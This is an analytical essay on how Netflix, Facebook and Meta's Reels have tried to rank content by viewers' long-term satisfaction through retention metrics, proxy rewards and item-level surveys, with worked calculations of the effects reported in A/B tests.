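Choosing what to watch next week resembles renting a DVD by post, because renters picked films days before watching them. The choice is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may pick the documentary to feel cultured and never play it. Researchers would have to check whether people watched it and were glad they did.

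The home-page test bears most directly on how Netflix should rank titles, but only Netflix could run it. Netflix has published no such comparison, so the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Both may be right, for different members or films. Researchers have since run related experiments on social media feeds.

### Retention and viewing time

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, named retention, the share of members who keep their subscription, as the main target for changes to the recommendations. So although Netflix trusted behaviour over ratings, it did not simply maximize plays. At the time, all revenue came from monthly fees and members could easily cancel, so the two argued that maximizing revenue through product changes was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members received.

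This argument was stronger for Netflix than for a platform funded by advertising, because an extra hour of viewing earned Netflix nothing directly. It has weakened a little now that Netflix also sells advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026), Netflix expected about $2.7 billion from advertising in 2026, which is roughly 5% of its revenue. Even without advertising, people may keep a subscription out of habit or for one series. Much of the loss of members in 2015 came from failed payments, which better recommendations can't prevent.

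Retention is also hard to move and hard to measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that only a very meaningful improvement would change it by even 0.1 percentage points. If half the members in an experiment stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a change of that size. The standard formula for the margin of error gives the same answer:

```
margin ≈ 1.96 × √( 2 × p × (1 − p) / n )
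       = 1.96 × √( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 0.001
```

Here p is the share who stay and n is the number of members in each group.

Netflix therefore also judged new algorithms by viewing time, because changes that increased viewing tended to improve retention as well. It typically ran each test for two to six months, compared with the one or two weeks common on social platforms. But a series with 60 hour-long episodes can add forty times as many viewing hours as a 90-minute film, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought that counting hours gave long series far too much credit. Counting the number of different titles a member discovered seemed to give them too little.

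Netflix's reliance on viewing time affected how it interpreted its experiments. When retention rose but viewing did not, the team tended to attribute the result to chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. Retesting was reasonable with such noisy data. But a change that made people more satisfied with what they watched, without making them watch more, would produce the same pattern, and a second test could easily miss a small real effect.

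Netflix also distrusted what members said about other things. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few compelling options work better. They showed two lists of suggestions for people who had watched *House of Cards*. People often thought the list that included the original version of the series was better, but a list that leaned more on popular titles won the A/B test. Netflix judged the lists by its own measures of viewing and retention, so the test could not show whether the losing list would have led members to watch on fewer evenings but value those evenings more.

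### Rewards for long-term satisfaction

Netflix's engineers later tried to make the ranking itself better reflect member satisfaction. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention the company's "north star" but say optimizing for it alone is impractical. They treat recommendation as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the system observes a member's visit, recommends titles and receives a reward.

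The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays a title and 0 if not, which risks promoting clickbait. Pan and colleagues propose a proxy reward, a stand-in for long-term satisfaction that Netflix can calculate for each recommendation:

```
r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)
```

They don't publish the function f. Suppose, as an invented example, that a play earns 1 point, finishing the title 2 and a thumbs-up 3. A member has a 30% chance of playing a comedy and a 15% chance of playing a documentary. Once they press play, they have an 80% chance of finishing either one, but a 10% chance of giving the comedy a thumbs-up and a 60% chance of giving one to the documentary. The expected rewards are:

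```
comedy:       0.30 × (1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.87
documentary:  0.15 × (1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 0.66
```

The documentary ranks first only if a thumbs-up is worth more than 6.5 points. Including thumbs in the reward therefore gives members' opinions some influence, but how much depends on a weight that Netflix keeps private.

Much of the feedback arrives late or never, because a member may take weeks to finish a series and many people finish one without rating it. Waiting would leave the system out of date, so Netflix predicts the missing completions and thumbs ratings from what the member has done so far and includes them in the reward. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this adds no new observations. If a member never rates anything, Netflix infers their ratings from their viewing, based on how viewing and ratings are related in the data it does have.

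The engineers compare each new reward with the old one in an A/B test. Models that looked better on historical data often brought no improvement with real members, or made results worse. The engineers usually attribute this to a proxy that was not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. Netflix therefore still faced a gap between short-term reactions and its long-term goal after it had stopped trusting star ratings. The post does not mention anyone checking the new rewards by asking members how satisfied they were.

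### "Not all hours are equal"

Netflix wrote in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (July 2026) that time spent is only one part of engagement, and that quality and variety matter too. It defined quality as how much members "enjoy and love a title". This differs from Yellin's position in 2017, because Netflix now treats enjoyment as something to assess separately from hours. According to Stock Alarm's transcript of the accompanying earnings call, an executive said the company had measured engagement as "just flat hours" about 20 years earlier and had revised the measure about a dozen times since.

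Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that the company's "primary internal quality engagement metric" had reached an all-time high, but did not define the metric, and its contents are unknown. Co-chief executive Greg Peters told Stratechery in *An Interview with Netflix co-CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros* that Netflix had worked for well over a decade on valuing some hours of viewing more than others. He also said that Netflix keeps some of what it does from competitors.

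Netflix had a commercial reason to talk about quality in 2026. Total viewing had grown by only 1.5% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, and the company announced in the July letter that it would publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice. Morningstar remarked in *Netflix Earnings* (2026) that Netflix was again playing down a metric it had once highlighted.

In October, Netflix said that churn, the rate at which members cancel, was lower than a year earlier. The same month, The A.V. Club's *Fewer subscribers are using their Netflix accounts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that customers were spending less time watching. If both reports are right, viewing time alone was a poor guide to whether members would stay. Lower churn doesn't establish that people enjoyed their viewing more, since prices, new releases and competing services also affect cancellations.

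### Thumbs are not surveys

Members choose which titles to rate, if any, so thumbs ratings lack the random sampling of an item-level survey. A survey also lets the platform ask a specific question, such as whether a member is glad to have spent the evening on a film, whereas members decide for themselves what a thumbs-up means. A thumbs-down also removes the title from the home page, so some members may use it to hide titles they have never watched.

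No public source shows that Netflix uses survey answers to rank titles. The company's help page lists inputs such as the time of day, preferred languages, the device and how long a member watched a title. Pan and colleagues discuss plays, skips, completions, thumbs ratings and additions to a member's list. Netflix may use surveys to calculate its internal quality metric, but it has not said whether it does, or whether that metric affects which titles a member sees.

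## Facebook's news feed: asking whether posts were worth the time or good for the world

Netflix gave up star ratings because they were a poor guide to what people watched. Facebook, which ranks its feed mainly by predicted clicks, likes and comments, instead added more surveys. In the mid-2010s it had panels of users rate the posts in their own feeds. Best Practice AI, a site that collects case studies, quotes the ranking team as saying that the feed's order was getting closer to the one users would choose themselves, but gives no figures.

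There is more evidence for the years after 2017 because Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to Congress in 2021. Gizmodo later published 37 of the files on ranking, and *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes each one. Most of the known results of Facebook's internal tests come from these leaked files, often as summarized by Cunningham and colleagues. The files are good evidence of what employees told one another, but the summaries often leave out sample sizes and margins of error.

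### Meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. The company responded with a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which it built in just over a month and launched in January 2018. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reconstructed the metric for CNN from leaked notes.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the form the interaction took, and many put little value on having their own posts reshared. Staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, from which they predicted how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback. They then settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

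| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five words or similar units of text; a message or reshare could also qualify with a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word comment from a stranger, whether an insult or a compliment, earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

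The survey affected the feed only through these weights. Facebook did not ask people about particular posts or predict their answers. MSI was still an engagement metric, partly intended to get people to post more.

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2018 that Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that month that the company had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent. The 50-million-hour cut came in the last quarter of 2017, before MSI launched, so it does not measure MSI's effect on time spent. According to an internal note from November 2019, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018, along with comments, daily users and revenue.

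The gains did not occur in every country, and they did not last. By April 2018, MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had chosen 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The new weights gave a post 30 points for each comment long enough to count, so starting an argument was one of the most effective ways for a post to raise its score.

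A Facebook researcher who looked into the pattern that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In 2019, European political parties described a similar pattern to Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. The estimate had no comparison group, and parties have other reasons to post negative content. But a small A/B test could not have measured this effect, because it would not have changed what the parties posted.

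Facebook disputed the importance of MSI. A spokeswoman told CNN that it was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in ranking, and that the company had run three tests before launch. In a memo to employees, Facebook also argued that ranking changes on one network cannot explain wider polarization, since polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. That is a fair reply to the claim that MSI polarized whole countries, but it doesn't address Peretti's complaint about the kind of content Facebook encouraged publishers to produce by giving it more reach.

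Facebook lowered the weight of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and planned to set it to zero around October 2020. Before choosing zero over 0.5, staff asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Meta, as the company is now called, says in its current description of the feed that it shows a post less when it predicts an angry reaction.

In 2021 Facebook went further with political posts and gave no weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking them. Nieman Lab (2021) said that relying more on negative feedback, such as user reports, might make political discussion on Facebook a little more boring and a little less toxic.

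### "Worth your time"

In 2019 Facebook began to rank posts partly by whether people were likely to find them worth their time. According to the company's announcement, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), it surveyed people about which posts were worth their time and looked for features those posts shared. It combined these features with each post's type, source and engagement to predict how other people would judge other posts. Facebook used the predictions to rank links from May and extended them to photos and videos in August.

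Other surveys in the same announcement asked users who their closest friends were, how interested they were in a Page they followed, and how important a group was to them. Facebook then looked for patterns that set close friends apart, such as being tagged in the same photos or checking in at the same places. In July 2020 it added surveys about unwanted content and combined the answers with hides and reports to predict what each person would rather not see. It later tested more questions, including whether a post was inspirational, according to Search Engine Journal.

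Sethuraman and colleagues gave no results for any of this. The best-known figure comes from a leaked document about a 15-day test in 2020, in which Facebook added the predicted "worth your time" answer to its ranking of political content and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The document is probably the launch note that Cameron and colleagues list as *Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time*. The title suggests that the model inferred the survey answers largely from engagement.

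The result is encouraging because users were asked only whether posts were worth their time, not to spot misinformation, and the posts they were predicted to value still included less of it. This fits a broader pattern that several platforms described to Cunningham and colleagues, in which posts that score well in item-level surveys also tend to score well on measures of quality. But a fall in views of misinformation doesn't show that people found their feeds more worthwhile. Those views could also have fallen because people saw less political content of every kind, and 15 days is too short to learn much about retention.

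"Worth your time" is also a standard that nearly every decent post meets, so the question is more useful for pushing bad posts down than for finding the best ones. People at the workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that this question did little to separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it. YouTube has dealt with the problem by offering mostly positive options, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

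#### The dislike model

Facebook got a larger improvement in survey answers by predicting something else. Each post had a small X in the corner that let a user dismiss it. Few people give feedback of this kind; negative reactions on Facebook were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, or one for every 200. Facebook used the dismissals to train a model of the probability that a user would dislike a post, and put that prediction into the ranking. Compared with a control group, the results were:

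| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

Cunningham and colleagues date the analysis to 2022, but they cite Haugen's files, which reached Congress in 2021. So 2022 is probably the year of publication, and the test must be older.

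In this test, survey answers were the outcome, but posts were ranked by another signal. This is better evidence than a test in which a platform ranks by predicted answers and then reports that predicted answers went up. The summary does not make clear whether the 3.3% comes from real answers or from a model's estimates. It also gives no figures for sessions or time spent, so we don't know whether the improvement came with a drop in engagement.

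Facebook also looked at which accounts drew negative reactions from many different kinds of people. Using this in ranking improved answers to "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Requiring objections from different kinds of people makes it harder for a group of users to gang up on an account they oppose.

Meta still uses the "worth your time" surveys. According to its current description of the feed, the ranking system has more than 100 prediction models. Meta lists only the most commonly used ones, in three groups, by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The "worth your time" prediction appears to be in the second group, alongside predicted likes and comments, while clicks, shares and viewing time are in the first. Meta doesn't publish weights. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta has also begun training its video ranking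 on survey answers.

### "Good for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Unlike the question of whether a post was worth the user's time, this one asks about the post's effect on everyone. Someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still think it is bad for the world.

According to an internal document, Facebook asked the question to support models that would demote unwanted content. Former employees have claimed that the company chose the wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. If Facebook did this, users' answers agreed with its misinformation measures partly because of how it chose the question.

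In a leaked 2020 analysis, posts in the top 1 or 2% by reach got fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" ones. The ranking may have favoured harmful posts, but the difference could also be due to topic. Posts that reach millions are more often about politics or celebrities, and people are more likely to consider those bad for the world than posts with small audiences, such as a photo of a friend's baby. A fair test would compare posts on the same topic, but the published summary doesn't include one.

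Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. In the first experiment, Facebook demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported these results in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based on an internal summary that staff posted in November 2020. According to the summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which prompted the team to try something else.

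In the second experiment, Facebook demoted more posts but pushed each one down less. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

It makes sense that the weaker demotion lost fewer visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "bad for the world" post has a ranking score of 10 and the next post has 8. Halving the first score to 5 swaps the two, and the user sees a noticeably less engaging post at the top. Cutting it by 10% leaves it at 9, and the order stays the same. If the next post has 9.5, the 10% cut does swap them, but the replacement is almost as engaging as the original. A weak demotion therefore mostly swaps posts with similar scores, which barely reduces engagement, and Facebook could apply it to many more posts without losing visits.

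Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the *Times* had no decision-making authority. Neither statement contradicts the internal summary, which is about sessions rather than time spent, and a fall in sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration.

Roose and colleagues did not report how large the fall was or how long the tests ran. Facebook gave up some of the reduction in bad posts to protect visits. It is harder to say whether users also became less satisfied, because the survey did not ask them that. If people opened the app less because they missed posts they enjoyed, the first version may have been better for the world but worse for its users.

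### The two-year holdout

The fall in sessions might not have lasted, judging mainly by the test mentioned earlier, which Facebook called the minimal integrity holdout. In that test, users whose feeds lacked some quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years. The one-month result comes from a leaked document from 2019, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters on the MSI story. The size of the decline is not public.

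A company that wants to act on such a result has to wait for it. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024) that it is hard to convince people that a change that hurts metrics today will help in two years, when nobody knows in advance which changes will. He added that engagement terms had always dominated the ranking and still did.

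The holdout may be a poor guide to "bad for the world" posts, though, because the terms that mattered most in it were the penalties for clickbait and ad-filled pages, which are content that annoys the people who click on it. Cunningham separates such low-quality content from sensitive content, such as partisan speech and bad language, which tends to bring users back. "Bad for the world" posts probably include both. Demoting the clickbait among them might increase visits after two years, while demoting the partisan posts might reduce visits permanently.

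### Why overall satisfaction hardly moved

These changes altered what people saw and how they judged single posts. When Facebook asked about the whole experience, it found almost nothing. The leaked documents include these results:

| Document | What Facebook compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MSI ranking and a holdout | People reporting the highest satisfaction | +0.5% |
| 2018 | Recent MSI changes and a six-month holdout, 100,000 people surveyed | General well-being | No difference |
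| 2019 | MSI ranking, large samples | Satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, seeing important people | Not significant, or barely |
| 2020 | Various product changes | Satisfaction with Facebook, whether it "cares about you" | Generally not significant |

Either the ranking changes did little for people, or the surveys were not sensitive enough to detect their effects. Which explanation is right seems to differ between well-being and satisfaction.

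The well-being survey was large enough to detect a very small effect. If Facebook split the 100,000 people equally between the two groups, the margin of error in SD was:

```
margin ≈ 1.96 × √( 2 / 50,000 ) ≈ 0.012
```

The margin would be wider if the holdout group were smaller. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that well-being rose by about 0.09 SD among people paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. So if Facebook's measured difference was close to zero, the MSI changes had at most about a seventh of the effect of deactivating Facebook.

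Survey questions about well-being can therefore detect an effect of Facebook, at least when people stop using it. A new ranking formula is a much smaller change, since people still see many of the same posts from the same friends. Well-being also depends on health, work and family, so even a much better feed may add very little to it. The most likely explanation here is that the average effect really was small. Some people may still have been affected more, because an average change of 1% can mean a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

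In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in filings from a lawsuit by US school districts (Carrier Management, 2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings.

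HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression* reports that Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Internally, the company attributed the results to a "media narrative" about Facebook, while one employee insisted that they were valid. Meta's objection has some force, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Users in a ranking test don't know which version they have. Deactivation studies may therefore overstate the benefit of leaving, which would make the tiny effects of ranking changes less surprising.

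Small changes in users' satisfaction with Facebook are hard to detect with surveys. Facebook staff wrote in 2020 that such measures were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". For example, suppose that 20% of users normally report the highest satisfaction. If the 0.5% gain from MSI was relative, that share rose to 20.1%, and Facebook would need about 1.2 million answers in each group to tell the change from chance. If the gain was half a percentage point, about 50,000 would be enough. Most ordinary ranking changes are smaller than MSI, so they would probably need more answers.

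Collecting more answers would reduce the noise but would not change what people have in mind when they answer. In 2025, at the trial of its antitrust case against Meta, the Federal Trade Commission argued that falling survey scores showed that Facebook and Instagram had become worse. Curtis Cobb, Meta's vice president of research, testified that the scores mainly reflected the brand's reputation, and the judge agreed with Meta. The scores rose when Zuckerberg announced plans to give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical.

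Meta had an obvious interest in playing down low scores, but an internal presentation from 2020 had already described the surveys as a measure of the brand's standing. The scores also reflect more than publicity, since their largest fall followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which exposed failures in how Facebook protected people's data. Still, if one news story can change the answers more than a year of ranking work can, a flat score is weak evidence of whether the ranking work helped.

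Narrower survey questions are better at detecting the effects of product changes. In an ongoing survey, Meta asked users whether they had come across things such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. In a 2020 comparison with a holdout group, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. In another study, Instagram hid the like counts on posts. Negative social comparison fell by 2% but general well-being did not change, so a survey of well-being alone would have missed the effect.

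Surveys and behaviour also conflicted in evidence from the antitrust trial. Users told Meta that they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook increased friend content by 20% for some people and reduced it by 20% for others, time spent was virtually unchanged in both groups. The judge took this as a sign that people did not want more friend posts. But time spent would also have stayed the same if people valued the extra posts and still spent their usual half hour on Facebook.

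## Meta's video feeds: training the ranking on survey answers

Facebook's feed was built around friends and pages people chose to follow. Reels, its feed of short videos, also recommends creators the viewer has never heard of, so the ranking system has less information for predicting what someone will like. Meta has tried to improve these predictions by asking viewers about individual videos and training its ranking on the answers. It has published results from a survey that asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests. Its researchers have described in more detail a second survey, which asked viewers whether they would come back for more.

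### The interest survey on Reels

Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks the viewer one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta described the system in January 2026 and says it collects thousands of answers a day. The company weights them to correct for uneven sampling and for people who ignore the question. It then reduces each answer to a yes or a no, which removes some of the noise in how people use a five-point scale. Meta doesn't say which answers count as a yes.

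Meta's research found that how well a video matches a viewer depends on its subject, sound, production style and mood, and on the person's reason for watching. For example, someone who loves cooking may still dislike a cooking video with a shouting presenter.

A few thousand answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking network, which learns from the behaviour of everyone who uses Reels. Meta therefore trained a second, small model on the answers. It takes the main model's estimates of how likely the viewer is to watch, like or share each video, adds some information about the viewer and the video, and estimates the probability that the viewer would answer yes. It might learn, for instance, that people who watch a video to the end without liking or sharing it often say that it didn't match their interests.

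Such a model can be trained on few survey answers because it has little left to learn. But it relies heavily on predictions of behaviour. If its inputs are the same for two videos, it gives them the same score, even if viewers feel quite differently about them.

Meta uses the small model at two stages, so the survey can affect which videos are considered as well as their order. In the final ranking, Meta adds the model's estimate to the formula, giving videos a modest boost if the estimate is high and a demotion if it is low. Earlier, when the system gathers candidates, Meta uses the estimates to rebuild its profile of each person's interests and find more videos that fit. It also trains some of the models that gather candidates to imitate the small model.

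#### What the 48.3% measured

Before the survey model, Meta used a set of simple rules to guess whether a video matched someone's interests. It compared both methods with viewers' answers:

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Accuracy is the share of all videos that a method labels correctly. Precision is the share of the method's matches that viewers also call matches. Recall is the share of all true matches that the method finds.

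Social Media Today reported that Meta's recommendations had been achieving "48.3% alignment with true user interests" and that this had risen to more than 70%. This is wrong in two ways. The 48.3% is the precision of the old rules, which is how often they were right when they called a video a match, not how much of the feed people liked. The figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy, not its precision, which was 63.2%.

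Meta did not publish the share of rated videos that viewers called a match, but the three figures are enough to work it out:

```
1 − accuracy = share × [ recall × (1 − precision) / precision + (1 − recall) ]

old rules:     0.405 = share × 1.032   →   share ≈ 0.39
survey model:  0.285 = share × 0.724   →   share ≈ 0.39
```

Both columns give a match rate of about 39%, which suggests that Meta tested the two methods on the same data. For every 1,000 rated videos, about 393 were matches. The old rules labelled about 369 videos as matches, and about 178 of those labels were correct. The survey model labelled about 411 as matches, and about 260 were correct.

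The calculation also shows that the old rules were slightly less accurate than answering "no" for every video, which would have been right 61% of the time. Precision is therefore more informative than accuracy here. Videos picked at random would have been matches 39% of the time, compared with 48% of those the old rules picked and 63% of those the survey model picked. The 39% is only a rough guide to the quality of the feed, because it depends on where Meta drew the line between yes and no and on how it put the test data together.

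#### The live test

Meta then ran an A/B test of the model with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer broadly popular ones.

The improvement in ratings is the most useful of these results, because a model can predict survey answers well on old data and still fail to find videos that people rate more highly. If about 39% of ratings were high to begin with, a 5.4% rise would bring the share to about 41%. But Meta judged the result with the same survey question it had used to train the model. The test shows that viewers saw more videos that matched their interests, as the company intended. Meta published no results on whether viewers were also more satisfied with the time they spent.

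The 5.2% rise in engagement is surprisingly large. The best model in YouTube's test of shared experts raised engagement by 0.45%. Meta doesn't define "total user engagement" or report the test's length or margins of error. It used the survey model in several parts of the system, so the 5.2% may be the combined effect of several changes. Meta also says that every use of the model improved retention, but it gives no figure.

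Meta's public descriptions of its feeds reveal little about how much the surveys count. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions used in the ranking, such as how long someone will watch a reel and whether they will hide it. None is a predicted survey answer, although Meta says the page lists only some of the significant predictions. The equivalent page for Instagram, Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, does include one, the chance that a viewer would click "Interested" if Instagram offered that choice below a reel. It also lists a score for how informative a post is, which comes entirely from a large language model. Neither page shows how heavily each item is weighted in the ranking.

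### Asking viewers whether they will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper, proposed a different question. All eight researchers work at Meta, but they don't name the social media platform they studied. In December 2024 and January 2025 they ran three surveys on its video feed in 18 countries:

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely are you to return to the platform "to view more posts like this"? | 63,708 |
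| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Facebook uses the second question on Reels. Interest Matching and Worth Your Time are about the video a person has just seen, while Retentive Relevance is about what the person will do next. The researchers chose Retentive Relevance because psychologists have found that people's intentions predict their behaviour well.

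The questions appeared at random, whether the viewer had watched, engaged with or skipped the video. A survey that appears only after a long view misses the videos people rejected. The team also showed a playable thumbnail of the video above the question and varied the order of the answers. Before the main survey, they interviewed eight people to check that the question made sense, and seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions.

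#### How much the surveys overlap with each other and with behaviour

People who reported a strong intention to return for a type of content (Retentive Relevance) also tended to give it high answers on Worth Your Time (a correlation of 0.63) and Interest Matching (0.58). Retentive Relevance correlated more strongly with Worth Your Time for videos about motivation, learning or do-it-yourself projects (0.69, against 0.55 for Interest Matching), and more strongly with Interest Matching for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65, against 0.51 for Worth Your Time).

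Retentive Relevance overlapped little with engagement. Its mutual information with every engagement signal the researchers checked was below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The relationship could still be closer than 0.15 suggests. For two quantities that each follow a bell curve, mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the units. Survey answers and likes don't follow bell curves, so the comparison is rough.

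Several signals together can also reveal more than any one of them. An earlier version of *Retentive Relevance* (2025) stated that engagement alone could not reveal what the survey captured. The published version states only that engagement does not fully capture it. The weaker claim is correct, because the paper predicts the survey answers partly from engagement.

#### Predicting who returns the next day

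The main argument for the new question is that it predicts retention. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The model already knew the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the day of the survey, how they had reacted to the video, what the video was about, and basic facts such as their age group. The researchers then added one survey answer at a time:

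| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| + Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| + Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| + Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Only Retentive Relevance made a statistically significant difference. It raised AUC most for people with little history on the platform, for whom the model had the least other data.

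Some of this advantage comes from the question's wording. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say they are likely to return, whatever they thought of the video. Asking about returning can therefore capture plans and habits that asking about the video would miss. The model's records of past activity should account for much of that, but not for a change of plan, such as a decision to delete the app.

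The size of the gain is also puzzling. The researchers estimated that an answer of "unlikely" lowered the predicted chance of a return by 2.1 percentage points. This seems small for an answer that raised accuracy by five points, and they don't reconcile the two figures. For people with little history, "very likely" raised the prediction by 8.3 points, more than any like, share or comment.

#### From an answer to a ranking score

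To use the survey in the feed, the team trained a model to predict the answers of people who never saw the question. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as positive, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative, and the team dropped the neutral answers because they made the predictions worse. The model's output, p, is the estimated probability of a positive answer. It changes a video's ranking score as follows:

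```
final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost    = α                 if p > 0.76,  otherwise 0
demotion = β × (0.38 − p)    if p < 0.38,  otherwise 0
```

The researchers did not publish the values of α and β. With a base score of 0.50, and with α = 0.05 and β = 0.5 as illustrations, three videos would score:

| p | Calculation | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 + 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
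| 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) | 0.41 |

The boost is the same for every video with p above 0.76, but the demotion grows as p falls, from almost nothing at 0.37 to 0.165 at 0.05. In the wide middle range, where the prediction is uncertain, the survey has no effect and the order depends on engagement alone.

The team chose the thresholds by how often the predictions were right. Above 0.76, 80% of predictions of a positive answer were correct, but below 0.38, only 60% of predictions of a negative answer were. Leaving neutral answers aside, viewers would therefore have returned for about two in five of the demoted videos, which is a good reason to begin the demotion gently.

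#### Fourteen days of results

Bakhshi and colleagues compared the new ranking with the old one in a 14-day A/B test:

| Measure | Change (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
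| Negative feedback of all kinds | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Clicks on "not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The researchers label the changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, so at least that figure must be a relative change. With this increase, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about once more per year. The margin of error (± 0.026) is nearly as large as the effect, so the true change could be close to zero. Even an increase this small may matter on a platform with billions of visits, but it is tiny given how much the survey improved the prediction of retention.

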